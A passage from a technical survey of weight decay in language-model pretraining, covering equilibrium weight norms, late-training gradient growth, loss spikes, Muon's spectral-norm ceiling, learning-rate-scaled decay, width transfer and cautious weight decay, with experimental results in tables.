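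A long, gradual schedule gives the weights more time to adjust as their equilibrium size falls. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, trained a 932-million-parameter model with Muon for about 374,000 steps, with λ at 0.1 and a learning rate that fell from 0.0048 to 0.00048. Even at the final learning rate, a 63% adjustment toward equilibrium would take only about 10,400 steps, so the weights could follow most of the fall. Their average size did peak early and then decline steadily.

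For a scale-invariant matrix, this decline partly offsets the schedule, because the angular step falls less than the learning rate. It is harder to establish whether this hurts the final loss. Apte kept the norm roughly constant by making decay proportional to the square of the learning rate, and reached the same loss in about 30% fewer steps. However, *Tune the Baseline First* attributes most of this gain to poorly tuned baseline settings.

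Apte also objects more generally that constant decay pulls weights away from the lowest loss. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its loss is (w − 1)²/2, which is lowest at w = 1. With λ = 0.1, gradient descent settles where the pull towards 1 equals the pull towards zero, so 1 − w = 0.1w and w ≈ 0.91. The loss there is about 0.004 above its minimum. Lowering the learning rate does not remove this error, because it weakens both pulls equally.

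This objection is weak for scale-invariant matrices, or where a normalization gain can compensate for the shrinkage. The example therefore proves that constant decay can prevent training from reaching a minimum, but not that this measurably increases a language model's loss.

### Gradient norms rise late in training

The gradient of a scale-invariant matrix W is proportional to 1/‖W‖ if the direction of W is fixed, so it grows as the matrix shrinks. At the equilibrium norm for AdamW or Muon, the gradient norm is therefore proportional to √(λ/η). If the weights stayed at their equilibrium norm, a 100-fold fall in the learning rate would raise the gradient norm tenfold. They usually lag behind it, so the actual increase should be smaller.

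*Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* reports that the gradient norm more than doubled towards the end of a run that trained a 120-million-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens with a cosine schedule. According to Defazio, runs of 10 billion tokens, a common length for testing optimizers, are too short to show the effect. In Wen and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter AdamW run, the gradient norms of the attention matrices also rose as the matrices shrank.

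Xie, Xu and colleagues (2023) had already reported, in *On the Overlooked Pitfalls of Weight Decay and How to Mitigate Them*, that decay can leave large gradients at the end of training. They treated this as a frequent sign of poor convergence and generalization, and proposed adjusting the decay strength according to the gradient norm. In normalized layers, large gradients may be less worrying. These layers are scale-invariant, so the gradient can grow simply because the weight norm is smaller, even when the model is no further from a good solution.

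A larger gradient also has little direct effect on the size of an AdamW or Muon step, because both optimizers remove the gradient's overall scale. With β₂ = 0.95, AdamW's average of squared gradients adjusts over roughly 20 steps, much faster than the weight norm changes. Plain SGD keeps the gradient's scale, so its steps grow with the gradient.

Defazio's correction, which makes λ proportional to the scheduled learning rate, removed most of the late rise in gradient norm in the language-model run and gave a notably lower loss. This does not prove that large gradients caused the higher loss, because the correction also reduces total decay and lowers the angular step late in training. Defazio tuned the learning rate separately for each method but kept λ at 0.05 in the language-model runs, so a different constant λ might have closed part of the gap in loss.

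Decay also does not explain every increase in the gradient norm. In an image classifier that Defazio trained with SGD, the correction removed the sharp rise at the end but left a slower upward trend throughout training. A rising gradient norm late in a run is consistent with normal shrinkage of the weights, and the loss curve is a better guide to whether anything has gone wrong.

### Loss spikes when weights become too small

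Strong decay can cause more serious trouble. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026) argue in *Weight-norm Criticality* that it can shrink scale-invariant weights until ordinary optimizer steps become unstable and the loss suddenly jumps.

The argument concerns curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move. Suppose the loss near a minimum is hx²/2, where x is the distance from the minimum and h is the curvature. A gradient descent step with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηh)x. If ηh is greater than 2, each step overshoots the minimum and ends farther from it than it started.

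Halving a scale-invariant matrix doubles its gradient and also halves the distance over which that gradient changes, so the curvature quadruples. The product ρ = h‖W‖² therefore stays constant when only the length of W changes. Substituting h = ρ/‖W‖² into the stability condition gives the smallest safe norm:

‖W‖ = √(ηρ/2)

With η = 0.01 and ρ = 200, the limit is 1. Training is stable at a norm of 2, where ηh is 0.5, but unstable at a norm of 0.5, where ηh is 8.

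The same condition is equivalent to (η/‖W‖²)ρ ≤ 2, where η/‖W‖² is van Laarhoven's effective learning rate for plain SGD. Weight-norm criticality is therefore the familiar limit on the learning rate, reached by shrinking the weights instead of raising η. Li and colleagues predict spikes using the curvature along the gradient, because high curvature in a direction the step does not take does not necessarily raise the loss.

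They first tested the idea on small networks that recognize handwritten digits. Stronger decay produced larger spikes in networks with batch normalization or LayerNorm (another common normalization method), but the same amounts of decay did not do so in networks without normalization. In experiments with 100 random seeds per setting, 606 of 615 instabilities followed a fall below the predicted norm, and there were no false alarms. The prediction is impressive, but their main analysis filters out brief drops below that norm, which makes false alarms less likely.

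The evidence for language models is less direct. Li and colleagues trained a 187-million-parameter Transformer on 100 billion tokens with AdamW and a λ of 0, 0.5 or 1, and spikes became more frequent as λ increased. Stronger decay also led to more spikes with each of five arrangements of normalization layers (Pre-LayerNorm, Post-LayerNorm, Sandwich-Norm, RMSNorm and DeepNorm), but they tested these in a four-layer Transformer on an artificial task, finding the number 3 in a sequence and outputting the token after it. Transformer matrices are generally not exactly scale-invariant, and Li and colleagues do not claim that their formula gives the boundary for these models.

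Exempting the feed-forward matrices of the 187-million-parameter model from decay made spikes less frequent and also consistently lowered the training loss. The result doesn't show whether a smaller λ for every matrix would have worked as well.

A run can become unstable with too little decay or too much, so these spikes are consistent with the finding that decay stabilizes training. D'Angelo and colleagues used moderate decay to prevent divergence in runs where the weights would otherwise have grown too large for bf16. Li and colleagues produced spikes in their language model with coefficients five to ten times the usual default. In the random-weight model, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 cuts the equilibrium norm to about a third and more than triples the angular step.

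### Lower rank in attention matrices

A decay step alone cannot lower a matrix's rank (the number of nonzero singular values). Over many updates, however, decay can lower the rank of a product of two matrices, such as the product of the query and key matrices that attention uses to compare tokens.

Suppose one component of this product has strength s = ab, where a comes from the query matrix and b from the key matrix, and the loss falls by g per unit increase in s. Under plain gradient descent, the gradient increases a in proportion to gb and b in proportion to ga, while decay reduces them in proportion to λa and λb. If a and b are equal, both grow when g is greater than λ and shrink towards zero when g is smaller. Decay can therefore remove components that help the model only slightly.

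Han and colleagues measured this effect in one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models. They used a pseudo-rank because small singular values are rarely exactly zero. With the default λ of 0.1, the query–key product and the product of the value and output matrices were both nearly full rank. With λ = 1.0, the pseudo-rank of the query–key product was about half as high, while the other product stayed close to full rank. Decay at ordinary strengths therefore does not always produce low-rank attention.

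A lower rank isn't necessarily harmful. The models with a λ of 0.5 to 1.0 had some of the best pretraining losses in the shorter runs. In the Llama-2 models, however, the rank of the value–output product collapsed when λ rose above 1.0, and performance dropped sharply at the same point. The experiment didn't establish that the loss of rank caused the drop in performance.

### Effects that the average pretraining loss can hide

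Decay can also change how well a model learns from later training. Han and colleagues fine-tuned their pretrained models on twelve tasks, including mathematical and medical reasoning, commonsense questions and safety training. Models pretrained with a λ above 0.1 generally performed better after fine-tuning, unless the decay was strong enough to ruin pretraining.

The best coefficient for fine-tuning sometimes differed from the best one for pretraining loss. In the OLMo-2 model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the results were:

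| Pretraining λ | Validation loss after pretraining | Reasoning performance after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | lowest of the three |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | highest of the three |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | higher than with λ = 0.1 |

A developer who chose λ by validation loss alone would have picked the model that learned the reasoning tasks least well. Models pretrained with stronger decay did better even when Han and colleagues varied the learning rate, decay and batch size during fine-tuning. This makes it less likely that they did better simply because smaller weights change direction more at the same fine-tuning learning rate.

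Han and colleagues suggest three other ways stronger decay may improve fine-tuning. It reduced overfitting, lowered the rank of the query–key product and made information in the model's internal vectors easier for a simple classifier to read. These changes accompanied better fine-tuning, but the experiments do not isolate their effects. It is also unclear how far the benefit extends to much larger models or longer runs. The λ that gave the best fine-tuning results fell from 1.0 at 20 tokens per parameter to 0.3 at 140, and they acknowledge that a markedly lower pretraining loss may matter more in heavily trained models.

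Uniform decay may also make models worse at predicting rare tokens. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) reports experiments on models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters, using decay coefficients λ between 0 and 2. As λ increased, the loss on rare tokens rose, while the loss on frequent tokens and the average training loss barely changed. The average can hide this damage because frequent tokens make up most of the text, even though most tokens in the vocabulary are rare.

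The finding fits Nakatsuka and Kubo's result that rows for rare tokens end up smallest in a decayed embedding table. These small rows may not be the only cause, since decay also affects the output layer and the rest of the network. The main experiment used IMDB film reviews, a far smaller and narrower dataset than a pretraining corpus, so the size of the effect in a modern pretraining run is uncertain. Measuring the loss separately for rare and frequent tokens would show how large it is.

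## How do learning rate and decay interact when updates have a fixed spectral norm?

Muon gives every update to a weight matrix the same spectral norm, apart from small errors in the Newton–Schulz iteration. Scion, an optimizer that Pethick and colleagues introduced in 2025, does the same for a network's hidden layers. When the size of each update is limited, weight decay sets an upper bound on the spectral norm of the weights, and this bound does not depend on the learning rate. The norm usually stays far below the bound, at a value that depends on the learning rate.

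### A ceiling that depends only on the decay coefficient

Let ‖W‖₂ be the spectral norm of W. Suppose that every update u has a spectral norm of at most b, and that ηλ is at most 1, so the factor 1 − ηλ is never negative. The spectral norm of a sum is at most the sum of the spectral norms, so

‖W_new‖₂ ≤ (1 − ηλ)‖W‖₂ + ηb

Subtracting b/λ from both sides gives

‖W_new‖₂ − b/λ ≤ (1 − ηλ)(‖W‖₂ − b/λ)

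If the spectral norm is at or below b/λ, the right-hand side is at most zero, so the norm stays at or below b/λ after the step. If the norm starts above b/λ, each step multiplies the excess by at most 1 − ηλ, and the excess tends to zero if the sum of ηλ over all steps diverges. The proof requires no assumptions about the gradients, and it works for any learning-rate schedule because η scales the update and the decay equally.

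For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the version of Muon with the 0.2√max(m, n) factor has b = 0.2 × 64 = 12.8, so with λ = 0.1 the ceiling is 12.8/0.1 = 128. If the Newton–Schulz iteration leaves some singular values as high as 1.3, the ceiling rises to about 166. Under the older version of Muon, whose factor is 1 for a square matrix, the same λ gives a ceiling of 10. Theoretical papers usually set b to 1 and state the ceiling as 1/λ, which has to be multiplied by the shape factor to compare it with a real run.

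Scion's update rule contains the ceiling explicitly. At each step, it keeps a fraction 1 − γ of the weights and adds γρ times a matrix of fixed norm, so the decay per step is γ and the ceiling is ρ. In one language-model run, *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* uses a peak γ of 1/4,096 and a ρ of 50 for the hidden layers, so the ceiling for a square matrix is 50.

### Muon with decay as constrained optimization

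Decay can also be understood as imposing this ceiling as a constraint. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, prove that Muon with decoupled decay implicitly minimizes the loss subject to ‖W‖₂ ≤ 1/λ, taking b as 1. An L2 penalty instead adds a term to the loss that grows steadily with the weights.

Training can come to rest only where a step leaves W unchanged, which requires λW = −u. Suppose the gradient is UΣVᵀ with no zero singular values, and the momentum matrix has settled to the same singular vectors. Muon's update is then UVᵀ, so W = −UVᵀ/λ and every singular value of W is at the ceiling. The loss would keep falling if W could grow, but decay cancels each further step. If the gradient is zero instead, W can rest at an ordinary minimum below the ceiling. Chen and colleagues show that the resting points are the KKT points of the constrained problem,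 meaning the points that satisfy the standard conditions for a solution.

Muon and gradient descent behave differently even for a single weight. In the earlier example, with the loss (w − 1)²/2 and λ = 0.1, gradient descent settles at about 0.91 instead of 1. For a 1 × 1 matrix, Muon uses only the sign of the gradient, so each update has length η however small the gradient is. Near w = 1, decay shrinks the weight by only about 0.1η per step, so the weight reaches 1 and then oscillates around it, with smaller swings as η falls. If the minimum were at 15, the weight would stop at the ceiling of 10.

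Gradient noise brings the bias back. If each gradient also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1, its sign is nearly random close to the minimum, and the average push towards 1 is only about 0.8(1 − w). This balances the decay of 0.1w at w ≈ 0.89, slightly further from the minimum than where gradient descent settles. Momentum would reduce the bias by averaging out some of the noise. Since pretraining gradients are noisy, the constrained problem only approximately describes what Muon solves in practice.

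Chen and colleagues bound the distance from a KKT point. One term in the bound falls as 1/√T over T steps, while another depends on the gradient noise and shrinks only with a larger batch. They also prove convergence to a KKT point with probability one, but the proof requires, among other conditions, an infinite sequence of suitably falling learning rates, whereas a pretraining run stops after a finite number of steps.

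A related analysis by Sfyraki and Wang (2025), which Huang (2026), in *Muon as a Residual Connection*, summarizes, treats Muon with decay as a stochastic Frank–Wolfe method. Frank–Wolfe methods minimize a function over a permitted set. At each step, they find the point in the set that would lower a straight-line approximation of the function the most, and move part of the way towards it. Muon's step has exactly this form:

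W ← (1 − ηλ)W + ηλ(−bUVᵀ/λ)

The matrix in the second bracket is the target, which lies at the ceiling. Each step moves the weights a fraction ηλ of the way to it, which is one ten-thousandth when η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1. The coefficient λ therefore determines both how large the permitted set is and how quickly the weights move within it.

### Typical weights are far below the ceiling

With these settings, the random-update model predicts a Frobenius norm between 58 and about 360 for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, depending on how strongly momentum correlates the updates. A random square matrix of width n has a spectral norm of about 2/√n times its Frobenius norm, so the predicted spectral norm is between 1.8 and 11, or 1% to 9% of the ceiling of 128. In general, the typical spectral norm in this model is about k√(2ηλ) times the ceiling, where k is the momentum factor, between 1 and 6.2.

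The spectral norm gets close to the ceiling only if the updates keep pushing in the same directions. Even if they do so perfectly, a matrix that starts from zero takes 10,000 steps to reach 63% of the ceiling. Trained matrices are not random, so some of their singular values may be much larger than this estimate. Apte notes that spectral norms above 1/λ can arise in feed-forward layers. That is weak evidence that the ceiling restricts real models, because 1/λ leaves out the shape factor. The expert matrices in Apte's largest model measure 1,024 by 2,816, so at λ = 0.1 their ceiling is about 106, while 1/λ is only 10.

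The ceiling and the typical norm respond differently to the two settings:

| Change | Ceiling (b/λ) | Typical norm (proportional to √(η/λ)) | Angular step (proportional to √(ηλ)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double η | unchanged | × 1.41 | × 1.41 |
| Double λ | × 0.5 | × 0.71 | × 1.41 |
| Double η and halve λ | × 2 | × 2 | unchanged |

For most matrices, then, the typical norm is a better guide to weight size than the ceiling, which matters mainly because it guarantees that the weights can't grow without limit.

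### Decay proportional to the square of the learning rate

With a constant λ, the typical norm falls as the learning rate falls. Keeping it steady requires a constant η/λ, so λ must fall in proportion to η and the decay per step must be proportional to η². The update becomes

W ← (1 − λη²/η_max)W − ηu

where η_max is the peak learning rate. If η falls from 0.001 to 0.0001 with λ = 0.1, constant decay goes from removing 100 millionths of each weight per step to removing 10 millionths, while scaled decay ends at 1 millionth. Aaron Defazio's AdamC already used this rule for AdamW. Two later papers apply it to Scion and Muon and justify it in different ways.

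Under this rule, the ceiling rises as η falls. When η is a tenth of its peak, the ceiling for the 4,096-wide matrix is 1,280 instead of 128. The weights are unlikely to get close to that, because by then the updates are also ten times smaller.

#### Stable norms from independent updates

In *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, Jason Chuan-Chih Chou derives the rule by assuming that updates eventually become independent of the current weights. The squared norm then settles at a value proportional to η/λ. The derivation requires no assumptions about normalization layers or perpendicular gradients.

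Chou also tests the competing geometric explanation, which attributes weight growth to the perpendicular part of each update. Chou trained an image classifier with AdamW and rescaled the weights after every step to remove that part's contribution to the norm but keep its effect on direction. Accuracy was 77.15%, against 77.45% for ordinary AdamW, and the weight norms were nearly the same. Chou takes this as evidence against the geometric explanation of steady-state norms.

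A simpler explanation of this result is that momentum makes each update point slightly outward. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9 and random gradients, this outward push accounts for 18/19 of the growth in the squared norm. The perpendicular part of the updates accounts for the other 1/19, so removing its contribution should barely change the norm. The experiment also left the rotation of the weights intact, so it doesn't show that rotation is unimportant.

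Some optimizers, such as Scion, fix the size of the update after applying momentum. For these, Chou derives a typical weight norm that is √((1 + μ)/(1 − μ)) times its value without momentum, where μ is the momentum coefficient. Wen and colleagues' analysis gives the same factor as an upper limit for Muon. Chou derives the result for updates with a fixed Frobenius norm and postulates that Muon-style updates behave similarly. Apte's measurements for Muon support this. Under scaled decay, the cosine between the weights and the outward-pointing update was about 20.8η, close to the value of about 19.6η that Chou's formulas give with Apte's settings.

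In an image classifier, the best learning rate changed with the momentum coefficient μ, but the product of that learning rate and the momentum factor stayed within a factor of two. Chou also reached the same accuracy after replacing much of the learning-rate decay with a gradual reduction in momentum, as long as μ did not fall below 0.5.

Scaled decay had a small effect on model quality. Chou trained a 124-million-parameter language model on a 100-billion-token dataset with Scion and with ScionC, the version with scaled decay. ScionC kept the weight, gradient and spectral norms steadier, and its final validation loss was 2.838, compared with 2.846 for Scion. Both runs began with the same decay strength, so ScionC had less decay in total. Scion with a lower constant λ might have closed this small gap.

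Chou trained image classifiers for 30, 60, 90, 150 and 300 passes through the data, with three random seeds each. Scion with ordinary decay was more accurate than constant-norm ScionC at every length, by 0.07 to 0.24 percentage points. When Chou let ScionC's target norm fall during training, its accuracy was within 0.06 points of Scion's in all but the shortest runs. For AdamW, scaled decay raised accuracy at three lengths and lowered it at two, always by less than 0.2 points. These results suggest that keeping norms steady is easy but does little by itself to improve accuracy.

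#### Removing a lasting bias

Apte reaches the same rule from stochastic approximation theory. Robbins and Monro's conditions require the learning rates to have an infinite sum, so that the weights can move any distance, and their squares to have a finite sum, so that the accumulated noise stays limited. The schedule η = 1/t meets both conditions. With constant decay, the pull on the weights at each step is proportional to η, so the total pull grows without limit and can change where the weights settle. If the pull is proportional to η² instead, its total is finite and its influence eventually disappears.

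Apte proves that gradient descent with constant decay can settle away from the minimum, as in the example that ends at 0.91. For Muon, the proof uses a target matrix with singular values above the ceiling. If b = 1, λ = 0.1 and one target singular value is 15, the weights can never get closer than 5 to the target in that direction. In simulations of this kind of problem, the loss under constant decay levelled off at the predicted floor, while scaled decay brought it to zero. Apte also uses the result to identify an error in a convergence proof for Muon by Sato and colleagues, who took the limit on the weights to be 1 instead of 1/λ.

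The theory gives only limited reason to prefer scaled decay in pretraining. Its long-run guarantee is the same for Muon with scaled decay as for Muon with no decay, including the error from gradient noise, and it assumes that the weights stay bounded, so it cannot explain why some decay helps. Real schedules also stop after a finite number of steps, often at a tenth of the peak learning rate, so the pull from decay never disappears.

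Apte's experiments are more relevant. Apte trained mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, on about 600 to 650 tokens per active parameter. Every run used weight decay λ = 0.1 and a cosine schedule that lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak.

| Total parameters | Loss with constant decay | Loss with scaled decay | Reduction in steps to reach the constant-decay loss |
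|---|---|---|---|
| 73 million | 3.350 | 3.297 | 21.7% |
| 265 million | 2.971 | 2.915 | 27.5% |
| 520 million | 2.799 | 2.754 | 26.5% |
| 932 million | 2.675 | 2.630 | 29.4% |

These gains are much larger than Chou's, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the decay schedule's shape. On this schedule, scaled decay applies about 27% less decay in total, so a constant λ of about 0.073 would have been a closer match. Apte also chose the learning rate from short AdamW runs and did not tune it separately for each decay rule.

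It is unclear why the weight sizes reported for the largest model differ so much between the two decay rules. Under constant decay, the RMS weight fell about 60% from its peak to 0.029, which implies a peak of about 0.07. Under scaled decay, it held steady near 0.16. The two rules apply almost the same decay while the learning rate is near its peak, so the norms should have been similar early on.

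One possible cause is the recipe's width adjustment. At this width, the hidden matrices train at a quarter of the nominal learning rate. If the decay formula divided by the nominal peak instead of the matrices' own peak, scaled decay would have been only a quarter as strong as constant decay from the start. Chou's momentum formula then predicts an RMS weight of about 0.17 for the scaled run and a peak of about 0.09 for the constant run, close to the reported values. This could explain part of the gain in the wider models, but not in the smallest, where the nominal and actual learning rates are equal.

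At least one very large model, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, has used the rule. The lab pretrained this 975-billion-parameter model on 45 trillion tokens. According to Raschka's *inkling architecture benchmark notes*, the lab used Muon for the large matrices and made decay proportional to the square of the learning rate. Apte adds that the developers found the overall weight size stable across training lengths. This shows that the rule can work at scale, but not that it gives a lower loss than constant decay. Other large models trained with Muon, including GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, used a λ of 0.1.

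### Does Muon need decay at every scale?

Liu and colleagues call weight decay one of two crucial techniques for scaling up Muon. The evidence is less consistent in the baselines that Lion and colleagues ran to evaluate *Muown*, their method for controlling row norms.

At 124 million parameters, they tried λ values of 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 with a range of learning rates. Muon did best at 0.1, a sizeable improvement over no decay. For larger models, they compared only 0.1 and 0. The table gives perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

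| Parameters | Learning rate | Muon, λ = 0.1 | Muon, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 0.002 | **14.37** | **14.40** |
| 500 million | 0.001 | 14.44 | 14.54 |
| 1 billion | 0.002 | 12.33 | **12.20** |
| 1 billion | 0.001 | **12.27** | 12.32 |
| 1 billion | 0.0005 | 12.35 | 12.44 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.001 | 10.01 | **9.82** |
| 2.7 billion | 0.00075 | **9.96** | 9.87 |

Bold marks the best result for each combination of model size and λ. At 500 million parameters, the best results differ by about as much as repeated runs with different random seeds. At one billion, the model without decay has the better best perplexity, 12.20 against 12.27, but only because it does better at the highest stable learning rate. Decay gives the better result at both lower rates. At 2.7 billion, the model without decay does better at both learning rates, with a best perplexity of 9.82 against 9.96.

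These leads are only about 0.006 and 0.014 in loss, and each result for the two larger models comes from one run. The evidence for dropping decay is therefore weak at one billion parameters and somewhat stronger at 2.7 billion. Since the larger models were not trained with a λ between 0 and 0.1, a value such as 0.03 might have beaten both.

Training length is a plausible reason for the disagreement with Liu and colleagues, since a short run may end before decay starts to help. None of Lion and colleagues' runs exceeded 53 billion tokens, or about 20 tokens per parameter for the largest model. Liu and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, and decay outperformed no decay only in the later stages.

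Removing decay did not make high learning rates safer. At one billion parameters and a learning rate of 0.003, perplexity was 44.89 with decay and 110.19 without it. At 2.7 billion parameters, Lion and colleagues stopped both runs with a learning rate of 0.002 because the validation loss was diverging.

### Choosing decay when the model gets wider

Developers often tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it for a larger one, which only works if the best value transfers. Most of the direct evidence on how decay affects transfer comes from AdamW, whose updates do not have a fixed spectral norm. This evidence is still useful for Muon because the typical weight norm and the angular step depend on η and λ in the same way under both optimizers.

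The best-known transfer method is the maximal update parameterization, or μP. For Adam, it divides the learning rate of hidden matrices by 16 when the network becomes 16 times wider. Its purpose is to keep the changes in each layer's outputs the same size at every width. Developers must then decide what to do with λ:

| Rule for a 16-fold increase in width | η | λ | Angular step | Typical size of a weight |
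|---|---|---|---|---|
| μP with standard decay | ÷ 16 | unchanged | ÷ 4 | ÷ 4 |
| μP with independent decay | ÷ 16 | × 16 | unchanged | ÷ 16 |
| Square-root scaling | ÷ 4 | × 4 | unchanged | ÷ 4 |

Independent decay here means keeping ηλ, the product of the learning rate and the decay coefficient, constant. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) compared independent and standard decay by training Llama models with AdamW on 20 billion tokens. The best learning rate transferred well with independent decay and poorly with standard decay. Transfer without decay fell in between.

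They explain the difference through alignment, which measures how strongly a matrix acts on the inputs it receives. The relative change in a layer's output equals the relative change in its weights multiplied by an alignment ratio, which compares the update's alignment with that of the existing weights. μP assumes this ratio grows with the square root of the width, so wider networks need smaller relative updates. In the Llama runs, the ratio grew this way with width only briefly at the start. It soon fell to about 1 at every width, so equal relative changes in output across widths required equal relative updates, which independent decay provides.

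Large batches help explain why the assumption fails. A given token's contribution to an update aligns strongly with that token's input, while the contributions of other tokens align with it only by chance. But the batches contained about a million tokens, while the matrices had at most 6,144 inputs, so the combined effect of the other tokens could dominate.

Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP acts mainly as a warmup, which would explain why it works even if its smaller learning rate is wrong for most of training. With independent decay, a network 16 times wider starts with relative updates 16 times smaller than it would have without μP. As the weights approach equilibrium, the updates rise to the level they would have had without μP. An additional exponential warmup reproduced most of the benefit without using μP, although μP remained slightly more stable at high learning rates. Extending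 the usual linear warmup to half of the run worked less well.

Keeping ηλ constant may not always be enough for the best learning rate to transfer across model sizes. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) also found that the best learning rate did not transfer from its smallest model to larger ones with standard AdamW decay. The best learning rate again failed to transfer with one fixed setting of independent decay, possibly because the larger models were unstable. However, the best combination of learning rate and decay appeared to transfer.

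Square-root scaling suits Muon with the 0.2√max(m, n) factor. Making a square matrix 16 times wider multiplies the spectral norm of each update, before the learning rate applies, by 4. Raising λ by a factor of 4 keeps the ceiling b/λ the same. If η also falls by a factor of 4, the random-update model predicts that the typical spectral norm and the angular step stay the same too. Scion follows this rule automatically when γ and ρ stay fixed, because it defines the size of its updates by their spectral norm. Kosson and colleagues suggest square-root scaling for AdamW to keep the typical weight in proportion to its starting size, but the case for using it with Muon is so far theoretical.

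Results for Muon suggest that some adjustment is necessary. Lion and colleagues trained models with widths of 512, 768 and 1,280 and found that Muon's best learning rate fell as width increased, while the range of nearly optimal rates narrowed. The fall is consistent with square-root scaling, but the widths span only a factor of 2.5, which is too small to establish the exact rule. Kosson and colleagues expect alignment to be simpler under Muon and Scion, whose updates can keep alignment low and constant throughout training, but they ran all their experiments with AdamW.

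## Can shrinkage be applied only where or when it is needed?

Choosing a better λ changes how strongly decay acts, but decay still acts on every entry of a matrix at every step. Several methods restrict it to particular entries, matrices, attention heads or parts of a run. (Spectral weight decay, which shrinks only the largest singular value, applies the same idea to directions.)

| Method | Condition for shrinking | What shrinks | Settings to choose |
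|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decay | none | every entry | λ |
| Cautious weight decay | the update moves an entry towards zero | that entry | λ |
| Weight norm control | the overall norm exceeds a target (below it, the weights grow) | all weights | target and strength of the pull |
| Constrained parameter regularization | a matrix's norm exceeds its bound | that matrix | one or none, for setting the bound |
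| QK-Clip | an attention score exceeds a threshold | one head's query and key weights | threshold, in addition to λ |
| Temporary decay | the step falls within a chosen window | all hidden-layer matrices | λ, start and end |

Selective methods often apply less total decay than plain decay with the same λ. If a comparison uses the same λ for both, a lower loss for the selective method may only mean that λ was too high for plain decay.

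In *Tune the Baseline First*, Esther Xin measured how misleading it can be to test scaled decay, the rule that weakens decay as the learning rate falls, at the same settings as constant decay. In a model with 1.9 million active parameters, scaled decay beat constant decay by 0.035 bits per byte (a form of the loss that allows comparison across tokenizers) when both used shared settings. Constant decay would have needed 1.52 times the compute to catch up. But constant decay's best value of ηλ was only about a fifth of the shared one. When Xin tuned each method separately, the gap fell to 0.0026 bits per byte and the compute ratio to 1.03.

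The small remaining advantage appeared with all four random seeds. In a simpler sweep, the share of the advantage that remained after tuning rose from 10% to 21% as the models grew to 15 million active parameters. This trend is tentative because the larger models had one seed each and some of their best settings lay outside the range Xin tested. Even so, a gain of a few hundredths in loss is weak evidence for a selective method unless the baseline had its own search over λ and η.

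### Entries that are already shrinking

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious Weight Decay*, apply decay to an entry w only when the optimizer's update u is already moving it towards zero. Three of them also wrote the proof that Muon with decay minimizes the loss under a spectral-norm limit, and cautious decay is meant to remove that limit. Because the optimizer subtracts u, the condition is that w and u have the same sign:

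w ← w − η(u + λw) if uw ≥ 0  
w ← w − ηu otherwise

Suppose w = 2, η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1. If u = 1, the update and decay both reduce the weight, giving 2 − 0.001 − 0.0002 = 1.9988, the same as under plain decay. If u = −1, decay is skipped and the weight grows to 2.0010, whereas plain decay would give 2.0008.

This rule removes the bias in the earlier one-weight example, where plain decay holds the weight at 0.91 instead of 1. Below 1, the gradient pushes the weight up, so decay switches off and the weight can reach 1. More generally, for gradient descent in very small steps, Chen and colleagues show that the loss L changes at the rate

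dL/dt = −‖g‖² − λ × (sum of the positive values of gw over all entries)

where g is the gradient. Neither term can be positive, so decay never raises the loss.

If many sets of weights give the same minimum loss, cautious decay keeps moving among them towards smaller weights. In one example, a loss with two weights is lowest everywhere on a circle of radius 1 around (3, 3). Adam alone stops wherever it meets the circle, while Adam with cautious decay ends on the arc between (2, 3) and (3, 2), where one weight can shrink only if the other grows.

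Gradient noise weakens this guarantee. Near a minimum, the sign of a noisy update is almost random, so decay still acts about half the time. In the one-weight example, gradient noise with a standard deviation of 1 makes the weight settle at about 0.95, so cautious decay removes only about half of the bias. The paper's convergence bound for Adam also contains a noise term that shrinks only with larger batches.

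With purely random updates, cautious decay should act much like plain decay with half the λ, so the typical weight should be about 1.4 times as large as with plain decay at the full λ. This fits the measurements on a 986-million-parameter model, where cautious decay gave a final weight norm between those with plain decay and with no decay.

Unlike plain decay, cautious decay can also change the direction of a matrix. Suppose it acts only on the diagonal of a 2 × 2 matrix of ones. With ηλ = 0.0001, the singular values go from 2 and 0 to 1.9999 and 0.0001, so the rank rises from one to two even though decay only made entries smaller.

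The main experiments used models similar to Google's Gemma, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Chen and colleagues searched over batch size, learning rate, λ, warmup and momentum for plain decay, then reused the best settings for cautious decay. The final evaluation losses were:

| Parameters | AdamW, plain | AdamW, cautious | Muon, plain | Muon, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 338 million | 3.0136 | 3.0059 | 2.9896 | 2.9851 |
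| 986 million | 2.7142 | 2.7053 | 2.6968 | 2.6873 |
| 2 billion | 2.4973 | 2.4881 | 2.4803 | 2.4703 |

The gains are small, between 0.0045 and 0.0100, but cautious decay did better in every comparison, including three with a third optimizer, Lion. It also had the lower loss across a sweep of λ in the 338-million-parameter models. The best λ was almost the same for both methods, so lowering the baseline's λ did not close the gap. This is unusually good evidence for a new decay rule, especially because only the baseline's settings were tuned.

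Combining cautious decay with AdamC, which makes λ proportional to the scheduled learning rate, lowered the loss further. In the 338-million-parameter model, the loss was 3.0087 with AdamC alone and 2.9915 with the combination. This result comes from one model size, but it suggests that the two corrections don't fully duplicate each other.

A second set of experiments is harder to interpret. In a one-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on 100 billion tokens, switching from plain to cautious decay lowered the loss from 2.65 to 2.56 with AdamW and from 2.51 to 2.42 with Muon. These gains are about ten times those in the Gemma-like models. Longer training may be part of the reason. But an AdamW control run that applied decay to random entries, as often as cautious decay would, reached 2.82, which is worse than plain decay (2.65) or no decay (2.70). Random selection should behave almost like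 plain decay with a smaller λ, so its loss should fall between those two values. The higher loss suggests that the runs differed in some other way.

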